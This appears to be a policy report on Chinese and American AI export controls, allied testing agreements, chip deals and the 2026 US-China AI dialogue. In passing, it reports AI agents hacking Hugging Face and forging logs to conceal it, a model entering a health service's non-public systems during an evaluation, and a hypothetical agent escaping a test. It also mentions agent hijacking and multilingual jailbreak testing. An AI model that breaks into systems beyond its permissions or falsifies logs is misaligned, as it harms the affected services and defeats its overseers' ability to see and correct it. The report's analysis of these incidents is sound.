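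Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. If so, models that fall below a fixed compute threshold become more capable every year. If training became three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in late 2026. Distillation adds to the problem because training the student model may take little compute even when training the teacher took an enormous amount.

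He also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An official who enforces a compute threshold using outside estimates will misclassify some models, so in practice the government has to ask the developer for the figure.

Compute thresholds are still a reasonable first filter for deciding which models to examine, because a company can calculate its training compute before training starts and cannot lower the figure by deliberately underperforming, as it could with a test score. The European Union uses its threshold in roughly this way, since the Commission can also designate models that fall below it. Kaplan's evidence is also a weak argument against controls on chips. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A country's total supply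 of compute may still decide how quickly its laboratories improve, even though the compute used to train one model is a poor guide to what that model can do.

### After the deadline

Public comments closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty remained in force and the three tests were still in draft. The lawyers from the Dacheng firm whom 玉渊谭天 interviewed had joined the earlier consultations and were waiting for clearer operating instructions.

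A quarrel over the American rule on rented computing power followed the deadline. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington did not resolve the matter, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Presidents Xi and Trump had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved afterwards.

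### Safety rule, industrial protection or bargaining counter

Beijing justifies the controls mainly on safety grounds. The spokesperson said that criminals or hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. This explanation is convincing for the cyber entries, because most governments would be uneasy about a company selling such tools abroad, and CAISI and UK AISI test for the same skills.

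It is much less convincing for the rest. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) put the draft next to GLM-5.3, the open-weight model whose hacking ability had alarmed American officials that autumn. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to sell vulnerability-finding technology to one foreign customer, while the whole world can go on downloading GLM-5.3. API access is exempt as well, though a foreign criminal can misuse a model over the internet without ever holding the weights. (The developer can at least watch such users and cut them off, so this exemption is easier to defend on safety grounds than the one for publication.)

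Industrial protection fits the details better. Global Times quoted Chinese analysts who said that updating the catalogue was necessary for national security and for "preventing the outflow of core technologies". The same announcement covers the engineering of polysilicon plants with lines that produce 30,000 tonnes a year or more, which are a threat only to competing manufacturers. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, even though an obsolete model with no commercial value can still be dangerous if it helps to write malware. The top-ten test also fits this explanation, as do the exemptions, which protect the ways Chinese AI companies earn money and win users abroad. The companies took part in the drafting, and the Dacheng lawyers said that the text included many of the companies' requests.

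There is a precedent for using the same catalogue in bargaining. In August 2020, weeks after Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added recommendation algorithms to it, which gave Beijing a veto over the sale. The October draft came a month before the Shenzhen summit, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) treated it as a move in the competition with Washington. Yet work on the draft began in the first half of the year, according to 玉渊谭天, and in July Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. The draft also predates the American rule of November, so it cannot have been a reply to that rule. The summit may have influenced the date of publication, but there is little sign that it influenced the contents.

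The draft would give Beijing little bargaining power. China's export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which it has suspended, can stop American production lines, but requiring licences for closed Chinese models would inconvenience very few Americans, because the American companies that rely on Chinese AI mostly use open weights. That would change if officials stopped automatically licensing the publication of open weights. Airbnb and Cursor would then have to do without the next generation of Chinese models, but Beijing would also lose the foreign users it has spent two years attracting.

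## What allies are offered: export packages, technology agreements and joint testing

Chinese developers have won foreign users largely by giving their models away. American companies mostly sell theirs, and the Trump administration has tried to help them by packaging models with the chips that Chinese companies lack, and by having diplomats and federal lenders support the sales. It has also signed technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea that cover model testing and AI exports a few lines apart, but there is little evidence that countries that help to test models get easier access to American technology in return.

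### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the programme with Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, the day he published the AI Action Plan. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), commits the government to extending the American lead and reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. Groups of companies, called consortia, apply to the Commerce Department with a full-stack export package, which must have five layers:

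- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, cloud services and networks;
- data pipelines and labelling systems, which prepare data for a model;
- AI models and systems;
- security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or education.

Salesforce, an American software company, leads one consortium. Its package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system and uses Informatica's software to manage data, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Its AI agents can run on Salesforce's xGen models or on other companies' models. A foreign ministry could buy all of this from one group instead of finding each supplier itself.

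The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's export-promotion agency, published the detailed rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers its package to any suitable buyer. An American company must lead it, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model. Officials presume that the hardware qualifies if at least 51% of its value is American content. That may be hard to achieve while Taiwan makes most of the leading chips, but officials can still approve a package that falls short.

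Companies from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, cannot join a consortium, and no package can use their open-weight models. Other foreign companies can provide the model or most of the hardware only in exceptional cases, and only for their home country. A package for France could therefore include a French model, but the consortium could not offer that package to Kenya.

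The Commerce Secretary chooses the packages after consulting the State Department, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the President's science office. Officials use no scoring formula and have not limited the number of packages. They will designate any proposal they find to be in the national interest.

Successful consortia get priority for help from American diplomats, export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. The finance can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance or paid feasibility studies. *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the order by the think tank IAPS, quotes an Action Plan passage that lists the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation among the agencies expected to arrange deals. Trump's order sets aside no new money, and the International Trade Administration warned applicants that designation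 does not guarantee finance or a licence. Quicker licence reviews may be the most valuable benefit for a consortium selling to the Gulf, because exporting advanced chips there requires a licence.

Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department, which had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, designated the first 33 on 16 November. It planned to open a second phase on 30 November, in which companies can apply for support with a single deal without offering all five layers.

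Designation only adds a package to a list that diplomats show to foreign buyers. Applicants in the first round did not have to name a customer, so the 33 designations are little evidence of foreign demand. By early December, apparently no government or company had publicly announced a purchase from the list.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the government might approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce illustrates the problem, since it says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The trade agency partly anticipated this objection by telling applicants that they would have a stronger case in markets where American help could sway a buyer also considering technology from a country of concern. But it can designate a package for any market. The useful measure of success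 would be the number of contracts that a Chinese supplier would otherwise have won, which is much harder to count than designations.

### Safety evaluation is not a condition

The Action Plan did not specify which security standards export deals would have to meet. The trade agency's call for proposals uses cybersecurity standards. Applicants describe how they will protect the software and AI systems, and officials consider whether those measures fit American standards. The call names two NIST documents, a general guide to managing an organisation's cyber risks and a set of minimum security controls for information systems.

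A supplier could follow both documents and still sell a model that helps a novice make a pathogen. Applicants do not have to submit an evaluation of the model's capabilities or safeguards, and CAISI has no listed role in the selection, although it belongs to the same department. But officials weigh each proposal's "national security posture", so they could consider a bad test result if they knew of one.

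Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned buyers against DeepSeek after CAISI found that agents built on its models were easy to hijack. A foreign tax office that buys an American agent to read taxpayers' emails faces the same risk, but, oddly, the Commerce Department does not require the seller to provide a score on the same test.

One argument for leaving this to the buyer is that the buyer knows how the system will be used and can run its own tests. Extra paperwork would also slow American companies down while Chinese models are free to download. But the leading developers could attach a CAISI result with little extra work, since CAISI already tests their models. The requirement would matter more for packages built on smaller companies' models, which may never have gone through any government testing. Lutnick promotes the programme by calling the United States the leader in "trusted SI", and a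 published test result would give foreign buyers a better reason to believe him.

### The agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

The three Technology Prosperity Deals of autumn 2025 give the testing institutes a role. Britain signed the first on 18 September. BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal* counts 27 commitments in it, on subjects including nuclear energy and quantum computing. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments intend to promote AI exports that offer "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". They also intend to advance the partnership between their testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work on measurement and standards, study the capabilities of the most advanced models,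 and exchange staff.

The White House presented this as a change of direction in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), which says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The signed text does not mention refocusing, so the British government did not formally agree to it.

The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), which Japan and the United States signed in Tokyo on 28 October, refers to "advancing and refocusing" the partnership between CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Their shared mission is to promote AI innovation through a secure and trustworthy "ecosystem", and they are to study advanced models and their applications partly "to drive continued AI adoption". British ministers also hope their own testers will help AI spread.

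The Japanese deal also commits both sides to "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures", which presumably include export controls. The AI part of the British memorandum has no similar commitment. Japan is a major producer of chipmaking equipment, which Washington wants to keep from China, so the sentence on enforcement may matter more to American officials than the one on testing. The White House's summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), lists coordinated exports and technology protection before the partnership between the institutes.

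South Korea signed the same week. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* lists plans for trusted exports, safety standards and enforcement of protections for computing power. CAISI and the Korean AI Safety Institute are to work together on measurement and standards.

None of the three agreements is legally binding, a point that McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, made about the two Asian ones. They have also fared differently:

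- The Japanese memorandum took effect when both sides signed it.
- South Korea and the United States agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out theirs, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026).
- The British memorandum becomes operative only "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade deal. In December 2025, according to press reports, American officials suspended work on it because they were frustrated over issues such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. It is unclear whether the memorandum has ever taken effect.

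In the British case, the formal agreement on testing depended on trade concessions. The institutes had tested models together since 2024, before there was any prosperity deal, and seem not to have needed one. They carried on without the formal agreement and published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

The agreements do not promise any chips either. Buyers in Britain, Japan and South Korea, unless they were Chinese-owned or otherwise restricted, could already get advanced American chips without the licence that Washington requires for riskier destinations. That access therefore could not have been a reward for the three countries' help with testing.

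### The chip deals with the Gulf states

Gulf states need licences and have had to accept conditions to get them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements.

A year later, Qatar got a much larger deal. The Commerce Department (2026) agreed on 23 November to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar.

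QAI's share alone, 100,000 chips, is twice the roughly 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country like Qatar, not counting exports to approved companies. If QAI buys the newer B200s, its chips will add up to 3.6 billion TPP, more than four times the rule's national limit.

The conditions cover physical access to the chips, remote access to their computing power, and checks on customers' identities. BIS will monitor compliance. These are sensible precautions against smuggling and against Chinese companies renting the machines. The published terms do not mention any evaluation of the models that QAI will train or run, although with that many chips it could build a very capable one.

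The Commerce Department presented the chip deal with Qatar as a follow-up to a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which included direct investment in the United States. It also cited a $2.4 billion American trade surplus with Qatar in 2025. The stated reasons for the deal do not include joint testing.

### The international network and its joint tests

The institutes cooperate with one another mostly through a network that has no authority over exports. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the American institute as chair.

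In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK AI Security Institute became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their names earlier that year. It is a fair description, because the members spend much of their time working out how to test models in comparable ways.

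In a joint exercise led by Singapore in early 2025, testers examined whether AI models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Another AI model and human readers both graded the models' answers.

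The safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader and the human readers disagreed more in some languages than in others, so a laboratory that relied only on automated grading could misjudge how safe its model was in a language such as Telugu. The testers recommended culturally appropriate translations, tougher checks on an AI grader's instructions, and clearer guidelines for human readers.

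These findings matter for exports. An American consortium selling a health service chatbot in Kenya, for example, needs to know whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in Kiswahili. The institutes have developed a way to test this, and Kenya's institute took part, but the Commerce Department does not ask applicants to do it.

American testers led the network's first trial in November 2024, working with British and Singaporean colleagues on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The United States is not on the published lists of participants for the next two exercises, the one on languages and another in 2025 on AI agents. In the agent exercise, the other nine members looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, but focused on how to run such tests rather than on how the models performed. This is useful groundwork, but no government could have used it to make a decision about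 a particular model.

### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

The institutes grew out of a series of summits whose subject has since changed. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define which risks they would consider intolerable. Ten governments and the European Union also agreed there to set up the network of institutes.

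The French government called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and gave much more attention to investment and public benefit than earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while British officials complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

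In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, which focused on access to AI, skills and economic development. Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration is voluntary and places few demands on countries with frontier developers, which helps explain why more endorsed it. At the summit Michael Kratsios, the US President's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI and promoted the American exports programme, including a plan to work with partner countries' "national champions". Two months later, that plan became the exception for foreign companies in the call for proposals.

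Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Prime Minister Burnham hopes to make safety central again with his proposed Manchester Compact, but he has chosen to pursue it at the G20 meeting that November. The G20 is a smaller group that includes both the United States and China, so any agreement reached there would cover nearly all the leading developers.

### Whether joint testing earns easier access to chips

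Eight of the nine founding members that test models with the United States through the network face no country-wide licence requirement for advanced chips. But most of them are old American allies and would probably get the chips without the testing. Places that have joint testing or an alliance, but not both, help separate the effects of the two.

| Place | Founding member of the testing network? | Access to advanced American chips, late November 2026 |
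|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan, South Korea | Yes | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Kenya | Yes | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Taiwan | No | No country-wide licence requirement |
| Singapore | Yes; helped to lead the first joint test | Licence required since 19 November |
| Malaysia | No | Licence required since 19 November |
| Qatar | No | Licence required; up to 300,000 chips agreed |

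Singapore is the clearest example of an ally that cooperated with the United States on AI and still faced new export controls. It helped to lead the network's first joint test and led the exercise on languages. In December 2025 it also joined Pax Silica, the State Department's coalition on AI supply chains. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Three months later BIS put Singapore under the same new licence requirement as Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, none of which was a founding member of the network.

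BIS cited the risk of diversion, and there were grounds for concern. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% of its products there by value. Most of this was ordinary business, because multinational companies often handle their invoices in Singapore, but the practice makes it harder to see where chips end up. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and the Megaspeed investigation followed. Even a good testing institute doesn't solve this problem, because it examines models and has no power to inspect warehouses.

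The Biden administration's views on AI safety were very different from the Trump administration's, but it too had treated testing as irrelevant to access to chips. In January 2025, two months after the network's first meeting, Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 close allies from most limits. The list left out Singapore and Kenya, which had just joined the network, but included Taiwan, which was not a member.

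The rule treats Singapore the same as the other four countries, so it gives no sign that being a testing partner spared Singapore worse treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security can add more countries to the list if the Commerce Secretary first consults the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and testing institutes have no formal part in that decision. Officials could still favour Singapore when they review individual licence applications, but it is too early to tell.

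Other kinds of cooperation have not exempted countries from licence requirements either. Thailand got the same requirement as Singapore, although the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists a memorandum with Thailand on critical minerals from October 2025.

Britain's experience suggests that joint testing does not guarantee continued access to the models. UK AISI is CAISI's closest partner, but in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to temporarily withhold new models from it. Singapore has asked Washington for "trusted access" to chips. If it gets this access, it will probably be because it can show where each server went.

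## The US–China talks, and whether test results shape them

The United States bargains over chips with China as well as with its allies. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their officials discussed AI accidents and cyberattacks alongside tariffs, minerals and chips. A shared measurement of what models can do would help the two governments agree on what to limit or report. A frightening new American model was probably one reason Washington agreed to talk, but there is very little sign that any government evaluation affected what either side said in the talks.

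### Geneva, May 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

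In their official summaries, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. Chips have been part of the safety talks from the start. China-US Focus reported that the meeting ended without decisions or a joint statement.

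That August the two governments agreed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in July 2026, attributes this mainly to staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks, largely without the institutions with expertise in frontier models. That may have weakened the channel, but a new president with little interest in it could have ended a better-staffed one too.

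In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of July 2026, Asia Society considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The presidents didn't need test results to reach it, since no plausible benchmark score would have persuaded either of them to let AI make that decision.

### Beijing, May 2026

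Trump's second administration at first showed little interest in reviving the dialogue and focused on chips. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026, and its hacking ability alarmed officials in both capitals. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May, an American official said that the two countries should "establish a channel of communication" on AI, though its form was undecided (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

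On 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The US government made no matching announcement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the visit as a set of "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry.

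Asia Society took the American silence as an early sign that Washington's institutions were less ready for the talks. Trump may also have been reluctant to advertise the talks. He told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails", but that they were hard to propose while the two countries were competing. His Treasury Secretary, Bessent, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors".

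### Washington, September 2026

*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the AI talks in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major result for the next summit. The Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to complain about the distillation of American models. They had also suggested that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information about attacks. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, carried some of the American proposals to Chinese counterparts. Beijing had published no clear agenda, which, according to Tsinghua University, left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

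The talks had become more urgent in July, after nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and tried to hide the attack by forging logs. Nobody had ordered it. The Tsinghua paper cited the incident as a reason for the two governments to keep talking.

Senior Chinese and US officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, also took part. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short Xinhua report in China Daily, covers AI only in its last sentence.

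Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's short account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains little else. The White House also announced both, but called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two leaders had agreed on that term (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). The Chinese government continued to call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

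The rest of the September package had little to do with AI. The governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to give better tariff treatment to $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction, and China promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

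### The incident channel

Each government would use the channel to report incidents involving its own models. If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for an attack by the American government. By calling promptly, Washington could explain what had happened and help the hospital shut the agent out.

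The two governments had not publicly explained how the alert channel would work by the eve of the Shenzhen summit. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents count, or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, compared the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warned that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

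A recent case shows why the threshold for alerting the other government matters. OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether to call Beijing about an intrusion with no known harm to patients. Officials would learn to ignore alerts if the threshold were so low that most were minor, but a threshold set too high would delay any warning until the damage was done.

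### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave the most detailed public account of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss keeping human judgment in command of the technology (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

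Relations then got worse. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports of a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on advanced chips and rented computing power. Some commentators expected the scandal to end any hope of cooperation. MacCarthy (2026) disagreed in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, and expected technical discussions to go ahead before the leaders met.

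He was right that the subject would survive, but the talks produced little. The clearest accounts come from two American television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

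If the Chinese government confirms Bessent's description, the Shenzhen understanding goes further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the word "major" is vague, and may not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish. Neither interview explained how one side would check the other's compliance.

The November round apparently ended without a published alert threshold or a shared testing method. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the round, and Bessent's account of the trip did not mention a meeting of technical experts. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that two experts at a Brookings Institution event in October had modest hopes for the round. They wanted a structured, continuing dialogue and some way to communicate about cross-border incidents. On the public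 evidence, the two governments have promised both but have not shown that either is working.

### Why the Treasury runs the talks

Bessent leads the US side because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had put him in charge of. His Chinese counterpart is He Lifeng. According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials were also considering Ding Xuexiang, the senior Communist Party leader who coordinates technology policy, in September. The sources named Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, as possible participants. None of these people works for a testing body.

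This arrangement makes practical sense. Fudan University researchers noted that the trade teams meet often and have a stable way of communicating, which the Geneva diplomats lacked. Bessent also has direct access to the President. The researchers therefore expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls.

Since the Treasury is also involved in the classified model tests and the chip rules, Bessent is well placed to bring a test result into a negotiation about chips. But the Treasury is short of expertise. Asia Society pointed out that it has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and that Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part.

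CAISI has the best model testers in the American government, but Asia Society thought it would be a politically awkward formal counterpart for Beijing because it publishes unflattering assessments of Chinese companies' models. CAISI's standing in the US was also weak. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. The pause cannot have been complete or long, since CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July.

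China has a similar problem. Its testers are spread across universities, state laboratories and ministries, and Asia Society found no body in Beijing with a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of frontier models. If CAISI sent a team, it would have no obvious counterpart.

The AI dialogue is also at risk because it depends on the trade talks. The trade truce, under which both countries hold off on further tariffs, expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the officials who run the AI dialogue will also be fighting the trade war, and they may stop meeting.

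### What the two governments bargained over

Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). AI risk was on the agenda alongside several older disputes.

| Subject | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | New American controls; the H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence |
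| Rare earths and other critical minerals | Dispute over Chinese supplies unresolved |
| Tariffs | Framework for cuts on about $30 billion of imports each way, with the details still open |
| Trade truce | Runs to 10 January 2027; no extension announced |
| Farm goods | Trump asked Xi to buy more; a working group will meet |
| AI risk | Dialogue and incident channel agreed in September; "minimum guardrails" undefined |

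BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed to maintain the truce, whereas AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters story, expected its future to depend on their fourth meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Both reports could be right if the presidents promised to keep the truce but left the terms for later.

Discussing all these subjects together does not prove that the governments traded one for another. Bessent denied that the military understanding had anything to do with competition. Washington tightened its chip controls just before the summit without losing the AI dialogue, which suggests that Beijing did not make the dialogue conditional on chips. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought both sides preferred to start with easier subjects such as farm trade.

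Trade diplomacy seems to have influenced chip policy, since the truce probably explains the long pause in additions to the Entity List. There is no similar sign that either side gained or lost anything on chips or minerals because of a safety concern.

American negotiators may soon have less to offer on chips. According to MacCarthy, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Leaders of both parties in the House seemed to support such restrictions. If the bill passed, Bessent could not promise Beijing better chips without worrying about a vote in Congress. China may not want the chips much either. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply.

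### Results cited in public

Test results could influence these talks to different degrees. Officials could cite them in public, use them to set an agenda or an alert threshold, or change a position because of them. Each degree of influence requires different evidence to establish.

Public citation of test results is the easiest sign of their influence to check. A negotiator would have to name an evaluation, or at least state its finding, when explaining what the government wants from the talks. Bessent came close in May when he told CNBC that Mythos was a sudden jump in capability and that the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Trump told Fox News that the United States led "by a lot". CAISI had measured this gap, but neither man cited a government test in those interviews.

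American negotiators have talked about what models can do, but seldom about how those capabilities were measured. In November Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His remarks on CNBC, as AsiaOne reported them, relied on the attacks rather than on the cyber scores that CAISI and UK AISI had already published for Chinese models. Two House committees did cite CAISI's findings prominently that same day, and ten days later the British Prime Minister read MPs part of a letter from his testers.

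### Results that set an agenda or a threshold

Showing that test results shaped the agenda would require a subject that officials added because of a test, testing staff in the delegation, or an alert threshold defined by a score. Mythos is good evidence that officials added a subject for this reason. Chen reported that Washington was worried about a future Chinese model with similar abilities and wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks. These subjects reflect a capability that Anthropic and others had demonstrated through testing.

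Even so, the agenda had other sources. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident, and the complaint about distillation concerns intellectual property as much as safety. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators believed that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race. Trump held almost the opposite view, that he was negotiating from a large lead, and the two governments have no shared measurement that could settle the disagreement.

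Testing methods are also on the agenda. Bessent proposed that the two governments exchange best practices for pre-release evaluations, which would not require either to disclose its results. The exchange could still be useful, because if both countries used similar methods, each could better interpret a later warning from the other.

There is no public evidence of the other two signs. The publicly named participants include no testing body, and the governments have not announced any threshold. They could base one on a test, for example by agreeing to notify each other when a model first completes a simulated attack on a well-defended network without human help. UK AISI already runs tests of this sort, so the lack of a threshold isn't due to a lack of suitable measurements.

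### Results that change a position

The claim that test results shape the talks needs stronger evidence, because governments change their minds for many reasons. The best evidence would be a negotiator's testimony that a result led to a concession or a refusal. Without that, the evidence would have to be a government changing course soon after receiving a result, with no better explanation for the change.

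The strongest candidate for a case where test results shaped the talks is Washington's decision to reopen them in spring 2026. The administration had been lukewarm about talks for over a year, and its interest rose within weeks of Mythos's release. But a presidential visit was already coming up, and both governments would have wanted something to announce. Mythos probably made officials more willing to talk. It was an American model, though, and the alarm seems to have come mostly from what Anthropic and its partners saw it do, so this is weak evidence that government evaluations influenced the decision.

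Trump's position changed little. In May he wanted some guardrails but thought competition made them difficult. In September he was reluctant to add any, and in November he accepted "minimum" ones while still opposing strong regulation. The November chip rule followed months of press reports about smuggling and came days after the Nvidia scandal. BIS did not tie the rule to any evaluation.

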